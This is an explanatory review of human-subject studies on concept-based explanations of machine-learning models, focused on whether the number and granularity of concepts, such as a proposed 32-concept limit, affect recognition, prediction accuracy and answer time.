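# How the number and granularity of concepts affect human understanding of explanations

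## What concept explanations are and how understanding is measured

A concept-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's prediction, or its inner workings, in terms of concepts. A concept is a property that people can name or point to, such as an object, a part, a colour or a texture, and it serves as a unit of the explanation. Much of the research deals with image classifiers, which are models that take in the pixels of a photograph and output a label such as "bedroom" or "golf course". These models do more arithmetic than any person can follow. Some explanations shade the regions of the photograph that most influenced the result, and others show more photographs that received the same label. A concept-based explanation uses words instead, so a user might learn that the presence of a bed raised the score for "bedroom" and the presence of a sofa lowered it.

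The designer of such an explanation must decide how many concepts to include and how coarse or fine to make them. More concepts usually let the explanation match more of the model's behaviour, but they also give the reader more to do. Finding out how much a reader can handle takes experiments with people.

### A worked example

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran one such experiment online for *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They introduced participants to the idea with an example formula for the scene "golf course", made up of six weighted concepts and a constant.

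Three of the concepts count in favour of a golf course, with weights of 2.61 for grass, 1.85 for sky and 1.03 for a person. The other three count against it, with −1.94 for a building, −1.75 for a wall and −0.87 for a road. The constant is 3.71.

Each concept counts as 1 if it is in the photograph and 0 if it is not, so the score is the sum of the weights of the concepts present, plus a constant that balances the scores of different scenes. A photograph with grass and sky, and none of the other four concepts, scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17 for "golf course". A second photograph, with a building, sky, a person and a road, scores 3.78 for "golf course" and 5.83 for "street", so a reader who trusts the explanation should expect the model to label it "street".

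Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated the weights from the model's predictions, not from its internal workings. They used photographs in which people had already marked the objects, recorded the label the model predicted for each photograph, and fitted a logistic regression (a standard statistical method that weights and adds up its inputs) to predict that label from the marked objects. They added a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and could make the explanation longer or shorter by changing the penalty's strength.

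This kind of explanation describes the model from outside, by correlation, and can include unexpected concepts. In the same researchers' explanation for a bedroom, "sky" has the third-largest weight. The explanation also depends on the photographs used to fit it. When they fitted the explanation for "corn field", "dog" was among the leading concepts on one collection but not on another.

### Building the concepts into the model

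The alternative is to build a model that makes its predictions from concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks with two parts. The first part, g, turns an image x into a score for each of k concepts, and the second, f, turns those scores into the label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). They call the layer of scores a bottleneck because f receives no other information about the image. Training requires images that people have labelled for every concept as well as for the final answer.

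"Concept Bottleneck Models" presents one model that grades knee x-rays from 10 concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and another that identifies 200 bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. Making predictions from the concepts alone had little effect on accuracy. On x-rays, the best versions had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441, on a four-level grade). On birds, the best version mislabelled 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

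The user gets a list of concepts that the model actually depends on. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that one score and see the grade change. The golf-course formula doesn't allow this, because changing "grass" from 1 to 0 changes the explanation's score but does not affect the model. In the bird model, f is a single layer of weights, so a user could read it like the golf-course formula, with up to 112 terms for each species. In the x-ray model, f is a small network, and no concept has one fixed weight.

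However, a concept score may not measure the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues often trained the two parts jointly, which lets the network change how it represents a concept if that helps it predict the label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept scores back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. So a model may depend entirely on a score called "wing colour" that has nothing to do with the wing. Later designs also make the two approaches harder to distinguish. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes methods that convert a layer of a trained network into a bottleneck, and models with a side channel that carries information past the concepts. With a side channel, the concept list no longer accounts for the whole prediction.

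### Counting concepts

There are several ways to count the concepts an explanation uses. The largest count is the vocabulary, which is all the concepts the method could draw on. Ramaswamy and colleagues report vocabularies of 1,197, 660 and 112 concepts for well-known methods. Any one explanation uses far fewer. Their bedroom example uses 37, and the golf-course formula uses six. Researchers working on bottleneck models average this smaller count over all classes and call it the number of effective concepts.

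Another measure is the number of concepts that a person must judge in one image. This can exceed the length of each explanation, because someone comparing several labels needs the concepts for all of them. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' practice task, participants used a checklist of 11 concepts for four candidate scenes. The formula for one scene used eight of the concepts, and the formula for another used two. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a limit of 32 concepts based on an experiment that varied the total across the candidate scenes, so we can infer little from that limit alone about a vocabulary of a thousand concepts in which each explanation uses five.

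Granularity is how coarse or fine a concept is. "Bird" is coarse, "wing" is finer, and "striped wing" is finer still. In principle, granularity can change while the number of concepts stays the same, as when "palm" replaces "tree". In practice the two increase together, because anyone adding concepts to describe a scene soon runs out of coarse ones. The 32-concept checklist in the same study has separate boxes for car, van and truck; plant, tree and palm; pot and flowerpot; and even stairs and stairway. A participant looking at a palm has to decide whether it is also a tree and a plant. If people do worse on such a list, the cause may be its length, its fine distinctions, or both.

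Merging concepts can also lose information. In one formula from that checklist, a car adds 0.68 to the score and a van adds 0.41. A single "vehicle" box would be quicker to tick, but it could have only one weight, so the explanation would no longer distinguish cars from vans.

### What memory research can and cannot settle

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed tests in which people hear a list once and repeat it back, and found that they manage about seven items, a number now famous in psychology. People could repeat about nine binary digits, and about five one-syllable words drawn from a set of a thousand, although the five words carry far more information in total than the nine digits. He concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of chunks, meaning units already familiar to the person, however much each chunk contains.

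Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed the later evidence and found a lower limit of three to five chunks, about four on average. In his example, someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters "fbicbsibmirs" has four chunks to remember instead of twelve separate letters.

Chunking is relevant to granularity because it replaces many small units with a few large ones. Miller describes how a person can turn 18 binary digits, too many to repeat from memory, into six digits by renaming each group of three. But the person has to know the code well. Volunteers who had studied it for five or ten minutes improved less than expected, apparently because they were still translating one group when the next arrived. By the same reasoning, a coarse concept such as "osteoarthritis" should reduce how much people have to hold in mind only if they already know the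 concept, as a radiologist would but a patient may not.

De Jong, in a review of cognitive load theory, which comes from research on teaching, explains that the difficulty of material depends on how many elements it has, how much they interact, and what the learner already knows. Matuschak, in *Element interactivity*, quotes the definition by the theory's founder, John Sweller, under which elements interact if a person must take them in simultaneously rather than one after another. A standard example of high interactivity is how an electrical circuit works. Eight concepts that a person can check one at a time would then be easy, but the same eight could be hard if they were combined in a rule of the form "A and B, unless C".

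None of this sets a limit for a list that stays on the screen. The figures of seven and four describe how much people can hold in mind once the material is gone. Cowan explicitly excludes procedures in which a visual display stays in view while people respond, because they can then empty their memory, look again and refill it. A participant with a checklist does this, holding one word in mind while searching the photograph, then ticking the box or leaving it blank and moving on. Cognitive load theory does not set a number either, because the checklist items hardly interact. Whether the picture contains a wall, for example, does not depend on whether it contains a person.

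The part of Miller's paper on judgement is more relevant to the checklist than the part on memory. He distinguished the two and thought the number seven probably appeared in both only by a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Listeners who judged only the pitch of a tone conveyed about 2.5 bits of information (one bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives). Listeners who judged six properties of each tone conveyed 7.2 bits in all, or 1.2 per property. People who judge more things at once judge each of them less accurately. This is a reason to expect errors to increase with the length of a list, though accuracy in these data declines gradually, with no sharp drop at any particular length.

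### The hypothesis about chunks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, brought the term "chunks" into the study of AI explanations, calling the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks. They conjecture that how well people can use an explanation depends on the form of its chunks (raw inputs, meaningful concepts, or whole examples), how many there are, and whether they are structured, for example by a hierarchy or a rule that defines a new chunk from old ones, so that a person has less to process at once. They also list how the chunks combine and how the explanation handles uncertainty.

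They offer these as hypotheses to test, and they expect the answers to depend on the person and the occasion. A doctor at a bedside has moments to read an explanation, while a scientist may have days. An expert may prefer a larger model that confirms facts she knows over a smaller, more opaque one. The number of concepts a designer counts can also differ from the number a reader perceives. If an explanation of "bathroom" lists toilet, shower and bathtub, the designer counts three concepts, but a reader may well take them in as one.

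### What the experiments measure

Researchers who test these ideas report several different outcomes, and a finding about one of them does not carry over to the rest.

Concept recall is the share of the concepts in an image that a person marks as present. It doesn't penalize false alarms, so someone who marked every concept as present would score 100%.

Forward simulation is more demanding. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The practice task from Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that the two measures can be only loosely related. Its photograph contains a wall, a floor and a person, but in the published screenshot the wall and person boxes are ticked and the floor box is not. The first row below gives the scores from that screenshot, and the other two rows are calculated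 by adding up the same weights.

| Boxes ticked | Concept recall | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall, person | 67% | 4.81 | 2.85 | **6.46** | −0.43 |
| wall, floor | 67% | **5.19** | 2.85 | 2.85 | −3.47 |
| wall, floor, person | 100% | **6.44** | 2.85 | 4.22 | −2.09 |

Overlooking the floor moves the highest score from Scene 1 to Scene 3. Overlooking the person does not harm the prediction, even though recall is the same in both cases. The effect on prediction depends on which concept someone misses and how much weight it has.

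The design of a forward simulation test also affects what it measures. In this study, the interface added up the weights, and the researchers calculated prediction accuracy from the boxes participants ticked. They used only photographs for which ticking the correct boxes produces the model's actual output. The result therefore measures how much recognition errors lower accuracy. It does not show whether participants could have combined the weights unaided or understood why the model predicts one scene rather than another. With four scenes to choose from, guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

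The time participants take is the simplest outcome to record, but it is hard to interpret. A list with twice as many boxes takes longer even if each box is just as easy, and a slow participant may be confused or just careful.

Researchers measure preference by asking people which explanation they would rather have. Ramaswamy and colleagues offered explanations with up to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, next to a chart of how often each version agreed with the model. A participant who picked 32 may have been comfortable with that many concepts, or may have disliked having so many but wanted higher agreement with the model.

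## Recognising 8, 16 or 32 concepts in photographs of scenes

The proposed limit of 32 concepts comes from an online experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which people used explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts to predict an image classifier's output. People recognised a smaller share of the concepts when the list was longer, but the boxes they ticked pointed to the model's actual output about equally often at all three lengths. The argument for stopping at 32 is based mainly on a separate question about which explanation people preferred.

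### What the participants did

The classifier sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, too many to compare by hand, so each question offered only four. Participants saw a photograph, a list of concepts with tick boxes, and a formula for each scene, like the one for the golf course. The task screens labelled the scenes A, B, C and D, so participants couldn't recognise a bedroom and answer "bedroom". Each tick changed the four scores, and at the end participants chose the scene they thought the model had predicted.

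Another group worked without concepts. For each of the four scenes, they saw a row of ten photographs that the model had given that label, and they had to decide which row the new photograph belonged with. Their results show how well people can predict the model's labels from examples alone.

The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. On average, they rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of a few ideas and knowing the basics. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. The 8-concept, 16-concept and example-photograph groups had 25 people each, and the 32-concept group had 50.

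The last group is larger because the researchers had to shorten the task for it. Ramaswamy and colleagues had assembled five sets of ten photographs. Each set had five photographs of commercial and urban scenes, such as shops and markets, and five of homes or hotels. They planned for five people in each group to work through each set. With 32 concepts, the full set proved "too long and overwhelming", so each participant in that group saw only the five photographs from one of the two categories, and twice as many people took part. Every group therefore produced 250 answers.

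A participant with 32 boxes and five photographs made 160 decisions about whether a concept was present, as many as a participant with 16 boxes and ten photographs. A participant with 8 boxes made 80. Tiredness is therefore unlikely to explain a difference between the 16-concept and 32-concept groups, though it could explain part of the difference between the 8-concept group and the others. The 32-concept group also had only one family of scenes to get used to, which should have helped them if it made any difference.

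### Recognition and time

The table gives the results for all four groups, with standard deviations after the ± signs. The time per concept is the median time divided by the number of boxes.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Photographs per participant | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Concept recall | 71.7 ± 27.7% | 61.0 ± 28.5% | 56.8 ± 24.9% | – |
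| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Time per concept | 2.2 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s | – |
| Correct prediction of the output | 64.8 ± 23.9% | 63.2 ± 26.9% | 63.6 ± 22.2% | 60.0 ± 30.2% |

Recall fell by about 15 percentage points as the list grew from 8 to 32 concepts. It fell by almost 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts and by only another 4 between 16 and 32, so the data contain no sign of a sudden drop as the list approaches 32.

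The groups are small and the standard deviations are large. If the standard deviations describe the spread between participants, a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 28 points for the fall in recall from 8 to 32 concepts. Recall probably fell, but the size of the fall is quite uncertain. By the same calculation, the difference between 8 and 16 concepts could be due to chance.

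Each extra concept seems to have added about the same amount of time, so the times are evidence that longer lists are more work, but not that each judgement gets harder. Participants spent 2.2 seconds per concept on the shortest list and only 1.4 on the longest, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they hurried through the longer lists. Every photograph also takes some time regardless of the number of concepts, because the participant has to look at the picture, compare the scores and choose a scene. If this takes 8 seconds and each concept adds 1.2 seconds, the predicted times are 17.6, 27.2 and 46.4 seconds, all within 0.3 seconds of the medians.

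Recall may have fallen because people gave less attention to each concept, as we might expect from Miller's finding that people judge each property less accurately when they judge more of them at once. They may also have skipped some concepts. The interface treated an unticked box as a judgement that the concept was absent, so someone who looked for a bucket and didn't see one left the same record as someone who never read the word "bucket".

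The longer lists may also have contained harder concepts. The short practice list includes wall, sky, floor, tree, building and other things that tend to fill much of a photograph. The 32-concept list includes ashcan, bucket, pedestal, awning and "trade name". People may well overlook an ashcan however long the list is, and a simple classifier also does worse on pots and bags than on skies and roads.

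This second possibility could account for the whole fall. Suppose half the concepts in a typical photograph were on the 8-concept list and half appeared only on the longer one. If people still recognised 71.7% of the first half and 42% of the second, their overall recall would be about 57%, which is what the 32-concept group achieved. Then the length of the list would have had no effect on how well people spotted any particular concept. Average recall doesn't separate the two explanations, so we would need to know how often each group recognised the same concept, for example how often people ticked "wall" when it was one of 8 boxes and when it was one of 32.

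If long lists wear down people's attention, the designer of an explanation has to shorten the list, but the designer could keep a fairly long list if the problem is only that people can't see certain concepts, such as ashcans, and those are removed.

### From missed concepts to wrong predictions

One overlooked concept can be enough to change the predicted scene. Take the second photograph from the study's instructions, the one with a building, sky, a person and a road. Participants saw this formula for "street" next to the one for "golf course":

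street = 2.11 building + 2.06 person − 1.87 grass + 1.50 road − 0.88 sky − 0.68 wall + 1.04

With the right four boxes ticked, the score for "street" is 2.11 + 2.06 + 1.50 − 0.88 + 1.04 = 5.83, which is 2.05 higher than the score of 3.78 for "golf course". The rows below the first show how a single mistake changes the result for the same photograph.

| Mistake | Concept recall | Golf course | Street |
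|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 3.78 | **5.83** |
| building overlooked | 75% | **5.72** | 3.72 |
| road overlooked | 75% | **4.65** | 4.33 |
| person overlooked | 75% | 2.75 | **3.77** |
| sky overlooked | 75% | 1.93 | **6.71** |
| grass ticked although absent | 100% | **6.39** | 3.96 |

Someone who overlooks the building removes the 2.11 it added to "street" and the 1.94 it counted against "golf course". This swing of 4.05 is about twice the lead, so the prediction changes to "golf course". Overlooking the road produces a swing of 2.37, which is just enough to change the prediction. Overlooking the person produces a swing of 1.03, which is too little, and overlooking the sky increases the lead of "street". A mistake changes the prediction only if its swing is larger than the lead. As in the practice task, recall does not show which mistakes change the prediction.

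Because of how the researchers chose the photographs, a participant who made no mistakes would have scored 100% at any list length. Participants actually scored 64.8% with 8 concepts, 63.2% with 16 and 63.6% with 32, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Mistakes in recognition therefore lowered scores by about 35 points even with 8 concepts, and using 32 lowered them by only about one point more. For improving predictions, the large loss common to all three groups deserves more attention than the tiny differences between them.

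Prediction may have held steady while recall fell because many of the concepts found only on longer lists have weights too small to matter, though the study did not test this. The penalty that shortens an explanation tends to remove weak concepts first, so relaxing it tends to bring them back. On the published 32-concept screen, the formula for one scene starts with −2.73 for a skyscraper and −1.88 for grass, and ends with 0.07 for a mountain. Ignoring the signs, the weights for person, van, sky, palm, wall, earth, spotlight, trade name and mountain add up to 2.57, less than the skyscraper's weight alone. Overlooking the mountain lowers a person's recall but changes their score for that scene by only 0.07, which will rarely decide between two scenes.

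This can't be the full explanation, because the same formula gives −1.07 for a flag and −0.92 for a stairway, and people can easily miss a flag. The other obvious explanation is chance. At this level of accuracy, a single right-or-wrong answer has a standard deviation of about 48 percentage points, so the reported standard deviations of 22 to 27 must describe averages, most likely one for each participant. If so, the data are compatible with anything from a 10-point advantage for 32 concepts to a 13-point advantage for 8. Length had no detected effect on prediction, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate one.

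### What people chose when they saw the scores

The researchers calculated the concept groups' prediction figures from the ticks, so the figures don't reflect which scenes participants chose. Ramaswamy and colleagues list as a limitation that participants chose a scene without the highest score "almost half the time".

This result is surprising because the interface had already calculated the scores, the scenes had no names, and participants only had to pick the largest of four numbers. Ramaswamy and colleagues take it as a sign that the explanations sometimes confused people. Some participants may not have understood that the highest score indicates the prediction, and others may have doubted that they had ticked the right concepts.

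It also leaves the participants' own accuracy almost completely unknown. If the highest score was right 64% of the time and people followed it half the time, they could have been right anywhere from 14% of the time, if they followed it every time it was wrong, to 86%, if they followed it only when it was right and chose correctly whenever they departed from it. We therefore learn little from the study about how well people do forward simulation.

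The comparison with example photographs has the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concept explanations offer "little to no advantage" over examples, since 64.8% is barely higher than the 60.0% for examples, which took only 11.6 seconds. But the 64.8% assumes that people follow the scores, while the 60.0% must come from the scenes people chose, because those who saw examples had no boxes to tick. The gap of 4.8 points also has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The examples were clearly quicker, but it is unknown which of the two helps people predict the model better.

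### Choosing between simplicity and correctness

After the photographs, participants answered a question about preference. They read on the screen that they had seen only photographs on which the explanation agreed with the model, and that in general the two can disagree. In this text, "simplicity" meant the number of concepts, and "correctness" meant the percentage of photographs on which the explanation agrees with the model.

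Participants saw the explanation for one scene, "embassy", at different lengths. Below it, they saw the bar chart of correctness for the five available lengths, from 4 concepts to 64, and a sentence stating that explanations with more concepts explain the model's predictions better. They picked the explanation they preferred and wrote a short reason.

The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33% of participants), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. Some participants wanted a short list ("The lesser, the better"), and one thought that 64 was "probably too many". Another chose 16 after comparing the differences in correctness between the bars. A participant who chose 32 called it the most correct option, even though 64 was also available and participants were told on screen that more concepts explain the model better.

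These answers depend on how the bars in the chart rise. If they had stopped rising after 8 concepts, people would have had little reason to choose 16, and if they had risen steeply all the way to 64, more people might have accepted the longest list. How the bars rise depends on the model and on the method that produces the explanation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested several methods that discover their own concepts, and measured by computer how closely each explanation matched the model as the number of concepts grew. Four of the methods improved only marginally, or got worse, on at least one measure. Two others improved steadily and then levelled off. If a method gains nothing from extra concepts, a short list matches the model at least as well as a long one, so people don't have to choose between a short explanation and a faithful one.

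The answers to this question also call for caution because no participant had worked with 64 concepts, so those who rejected that option were guessing what it would be like. In addition, people choosing from an ordered list often favour the middle option, which here was 16.

### Does the evidence support a limit of 32?

In the abstract of the published paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues call 32 an upper bound "beyond which the explanations are much less practically useful". The recognition task cannot show this because it did not test more than 32 concepts. Within the range it tested, there was no sharp change near 32. The time per extra concept stayed about the same, recall fell mostly between 8 and 16, and the prediction scores hardly changed. For recall, 8 concepts are therefore better than 32, but the prediction scores alone give no reason to stop at 32.

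The limit of 32 therefore has to be based on participants' preferences, but these don't single out 32 either. About 94% of participants chose 32 concepts or fewer, but about 73% chose 16 or fewer, so majority preference would support a limit of 16 just as well. And since participants had no option between 32 and 64, their answers would also fit a limit of 40 or 50.

The best evidence of overload is probably the researchers' decision to cut the number of photographs. At 46.2 seconds each, ten photographs would have taken nearly eight minutes and required 320 decisions about concepts. That is a good reason not to ask people to check many photographs against a long list, but it is less clear whether it applies to someone who reads one explanation once. A concept bottleneck model also scores the concepts itself, so the reader can check only the few that matter most.

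The choice of photographs is a more serious problem. The main argument for a longer explanation is that it agrees with the model more often. But all the groups worked on the same photographs, and every explanation agreed with the model on them, so the study could not test this advantage.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an 8-concept explanation agrees with the model on 60% of all photographs and a 32-concept explanation on 80%. Suppose also that, when the explanation agrees, the concepts people tick lead to the right scene 64.8% and 63.6% of the time, as they did in the study. People would then reach the right scene through a correct explanation on 39% of all photographs with the short list (0.60 × 0.648) and on 51% with the long one (0.80 × 0.636). This leaves out correct predictions reached by mistake, and the extra photographs might be harder to judge. But if people's accuracy really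 changes as little with list length as the study suggests, a longer list that agrees with the model more often should produce better predictions overall, which makes the study's own results an argument against a strict limit.

Keeping explanations to 32 terms or fewer is still a reasonable rule of thumb, because few people will want to read one with 64. But it is a mistake to treat 32 as a measured limit on what people can understand.

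Later work has sometimes read too much into the study's small differences in accuracy. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) presents a method that explains a vision model with sets of concepts, and scores it partly by how many of its explanations are short. The paper cites the study for a "strict upper bound of 32" and notes that accuracy was highest with at most 8 concepts. It describes this range as optimal for human accuracy, and counts the method as successful because most of its explanations fall within it. But accuracy in this range was only 1.2 points higher than with 32 concepts, and the scores in these groups had standard deviations above 20 points. Repeating the experiment could easily reverse such a small difference.

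### Studies since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment, and no human study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary only the number of visual concepts. Recent experiments with people tend to fix the number in advance, and it differs widely between experiments.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) includes a study in which participants used just six concepts to tell two species of sparrow apart. The researchers chose concepts that differ between the species, such as a yellow eyebrow and a striped chest, and left out those that seemed too subjective, such as the main colour of the body. They also kept only photographs in which all the relevant parts of the bird are clearly visible. These choices remove much of the recognition problem that lowered scores so much in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, but the results don't show how many such concepts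 people could handle.

*ConEx* (2026) reports user studies with 58 participants that kept the ten most influential concepts per class for every method. *Clarity* (2026) asked people to judge whether a model's prediction was correct from a colour-coded list of concepts. It capped the list at 70, more than twice the supposed upper bound, to avoid overwhelming participants.

The examples in *Clarity* also show why it is hard to study the number of concepts separately from their accuracy. For one photograph, one method selected 20 concepts, of which 10 were correct, and another selected 54, of which 11 were correct. The second list therefore had 43 wrong concepts, compared with 10 in the first. If people did worse with the second list, we could not tell whether the cause was its length or its errors.

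*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) comes closer to varying the length of explanations, although its explanations consisted of symbols instead of concepts in photographs. The 99 participants worked with explanations in one of four forms: with all details present, with irrelevant details removed, with details grouped into clusters, or with both changes. The form affected how long people took (p = 0.001) and how accurate they were, though the effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). The groups were small and uneven, from 15 to 44 people. The result gives some support to the idea that removing irrelevant material helps, but it doesn't show how many visual concepts to keep.

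*ConSim* (2025) varies the number of concepts from 3 to 500, but uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, in place of human participants. The best number was often very high. According to the paper, this is because it displayed only the most important concepts, however many the method had found, so finding more concepts didn't lengthen the list to read. A designer can therefore let a method draw on hundreds of concepts and still show the reader only a few at a time.

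## Following rules that contain one, three or five intermediate concepts

People could judge the objects on the scene checklist one at a time, but a rule can use an intermediate concept, which another rule defines and the reader has to work out first. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that each intermediate concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer a question. People were also slower when a concept had a name than when the rules repeated its definition, although the researchers had expected names to save time.

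The explanations in these experiments were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Engineers can train a decision set as the model itself or fit one to imitate a more complex model. Lage and colleagues instead wrote the rules by hand to control their exact form, so the experiments tested how people read rules but not how well rules describe a real model.

### Why aliens?

The researchers made the rules about imaginary aliens to keep people from answering from what they already knew, as they might with a rule about sore throats and antibiotics. In the recipe domain, the rules described which foods an alien likes in which situations, and in the clinical domain they described which drugs treat its symptoms. Every question involved a new alien, so nothing learned about one applied to the next.

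An on-screen dictionary listed which foods count as grains, which drugs are antibiotics, and so on. The drugs were invented, and each name started with the same letter as the drug's class (Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin are antibiotics) so that the names would be about as easy to handle as food names. The rules had the same form in both domains, but the stakes were higher for drugs, because a wrong drug could be fatal while a wrong meal is unpleasant.

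Here is a small rule set of this kind, written in two ways. The definition of "windy" comes from an example in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study. The other rules are invented.

| Concept named | Concept written out |
|---|---|
| coughing or checking the news → windy | |
| windy and weekend → fruit or grains | (coughing or checking the news) and weekend → fruit or grains |
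| windy and laughing → vegetables | (coughing or checking the news) and laughing → vegetables |
| raining → dairy or spices | raining → dairy or spices |

Suppose the alien is coughing and it is the weekend. Participants faced three kinds of question about such a case:

- **Simulation:** what will the system recommend? Coughing makes it "windy", and "windy" on a weekend leads to fruit or grains.
- **Verification:** the system has suggested rice. Does this fit the rules? It does, because the dictionary lists rice as a grain.
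- **Counterfactual:** would that answer change if "weekend" became "laughing"? It would, because the alien would then want vegetables.

Both versions of the rule set give the same answers. Lage and colleagues call the condition "coughing or checking the news" a cognitive chunk in both versions, and describe the chunk as explicit if it has a name and implicit if it doesn't. But a reader who has just learned the condition may still see it as two separate conditions.

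### What each concept cost

The researchers recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, with a separate group of 150 for each of six experiments. Three experiments used recipes and three used medicine. In each domain, one experiment varied the size of the rule set, one varied the intermediate concepts, and one varied how often the alien's observed conditions appeared in the rules. After exclusions, 367 people remained, including 117 who had worked with intermediate concepts.

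Those 117 people each answered 18 questions. They saw rule sets with one, three or five intermediate concepts, in both the named and the written-out form, and answered all three kinds of question about each. Apart from the definitions, every set had four rules, each with three terms in its conclusion. Participants needed all the intermediate concepts to reach the answer, so they couldn't just look for the relevant one.

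Each additional concept increased the answer time by 6.04 seconds in the clinical domain and 5.88 seconds in the recipe domain, so going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds. In the experiment on size, each additional line added only 1.17 seconds in the clinical domain and 1.01 seconds in the recipe domain, and each additional term in the conclusions added 2.35 and 1.57 seconds, respectively. Repeating the observed conditions more often had no detectable effect on answer time.

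People had to use every intermediate concept, but they could probably dismiss most of the extra lines at a glance, because in the experiment on size each input appeared three times however long the rule set was. An extra line that people had to use might have taken much more than a second, so the two figures don't show that a concept is about six times as demanding as a line.

Participants answered faster when the concepts had no names, by an average of 13.0 seconds in the clinical domain and 7.9 seconds in the recipe domain across sets with one, three and five concepts. We expect the gap to grow with the number of concepts, since each named concept has its own definition, but the published analysis does not test this. It also combines named and unnamed concepts when estimating how much time each concept adds, so designers can't use that estimate to predict the effect of adding one more named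 concept.

Where an effect of size was significant in only one domain, the paper's text identifies it as the recipe domain, but its tables show the clinical one. The labels may be swapped in either the text or the tables, so the 13.0-second gap could belong to recipes. This doesn't affect the main results on intermediate concepts, which were significant in both domains.

After each question, participants rated how hard the rules were to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Each added concept raised the rating by 0.18 points in the clinical domain and 0.25 in the recipe domain, so participants rated rules with five concepts 0.7 to 1.0 points harder than rules with one. They also rated written-out concepts as slightly easier, although this difference was significant in only one domain. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), a conference paper by the same team on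 the same data, reports that participants received a flat $3 for a session that took 19 minutes on average. Questions that took longer therefore lowered their hourly pay, which may have made those questions feel harder.

### Why would a name slow people down?

The simplest explanation is that each named concept needs an extra line to define it. The named sets averaged three more lines than the written-out ones. At about one second per line, those lines account for only 3 to 3.5 seconds of the 8-to-13-second gap, unless a definition takes much longer to read than an ordinary rule.

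Names also make the answer harder to find. The interface printed input conditions in blue, so a participant whose alien was coughing could look for the blue word "coughing". In the written-out version, that word is in the rule that gives the answer, but in the named version it is in the definition of "windy", so the participant has to remember "windy" and search the list again. Lage and colleagues suggest that resolving one long line may be easier than resolving two short ones, and that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the difference.

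The names in this experiment also had little chance to be useful. A name saves reading only if it replaces a long condition or appears many times. Suppose a condition has m terms and the rules use it k times. Writing it out takes km terms. Naming it takes m terms for the definition, one for the new name, and k for its uses, which makes m + k + 1. The named version is shorter only if

(k − 1)(m − 1) > 2.

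Each named concept in the experiment appeared twice in the rules (k = 2), so naming a condition shortens the text only if the condition has at least four terms. "Coughing or checking the news" has two, so the example rules use four terms for it when it is written out both times and five when it is named.

The participants were also unfamiliar with what the names stood for. They knew the word "windy", but not as a word for coughing or checking the news, and the next alien came with different rules. People gain little from a code they have only just met, as we would expect from the research on chunking. In the conference paper, Lage and colleagues call for follow-up studies that vary how familiar a concept is and how often the rules use it. Until someone runs those studies, the result is a reason for designers to be wary of inventing a term for one short explanation, but not to avoid terms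 their readers already use every day.

### What happened to accuracy

None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. However, the researchers told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed and set no time limit, so a careful person would spend more time on a harder question. In pilot studies, when the researchers set time limits or asked for quick answers, accuracy fell sharply because people guessed rather than leave questions unanswered. Lage and colleagues expect that, under time pressure, the changes that slowed participants down would cause errors instead.

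The threshold for significance was also strict. The researchers corrected for the number of tests, and with 66 tests in the published tables, a p-value had to be below about 0.0008. In the clinical domain, accuracy was lower for longer conclusions with a p-value of 0.011, which would count as significant in many single experiments. The absence of significant effects is therefore only weak evidence that the form of the rules makes no difference to accuracy.

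The estimated effects on accuracy are small, at least for intermediate concepts. For someone who would otherwise answer 85% of questions correctly, the regression predicts that going from one concept to five would lower accuracy to about 83%. Writing the concepts out instead of naming them would lower it to about 82% or 83%, depending on the domain. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. But the estimated effect of writing concepts out is negative in both domains, so people may have answered faster without names partly because they were slightly less careful.

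The reported times also include only correct answers. The increase of six seconds per concept would therefore exclude, for example, someone who spent two minutes on five named concepts and then answered incorrectly.

### Who was left out

The researchers excluded 533 of the 900 people they recruited, or 59%. Participants first worked through a tutorial and three practice questions, one of each kind. Anyone who made a mistake got a second set of three. The researchers excluded people who made mistakes in both sets, and six others who took more than five minutes on a single question.

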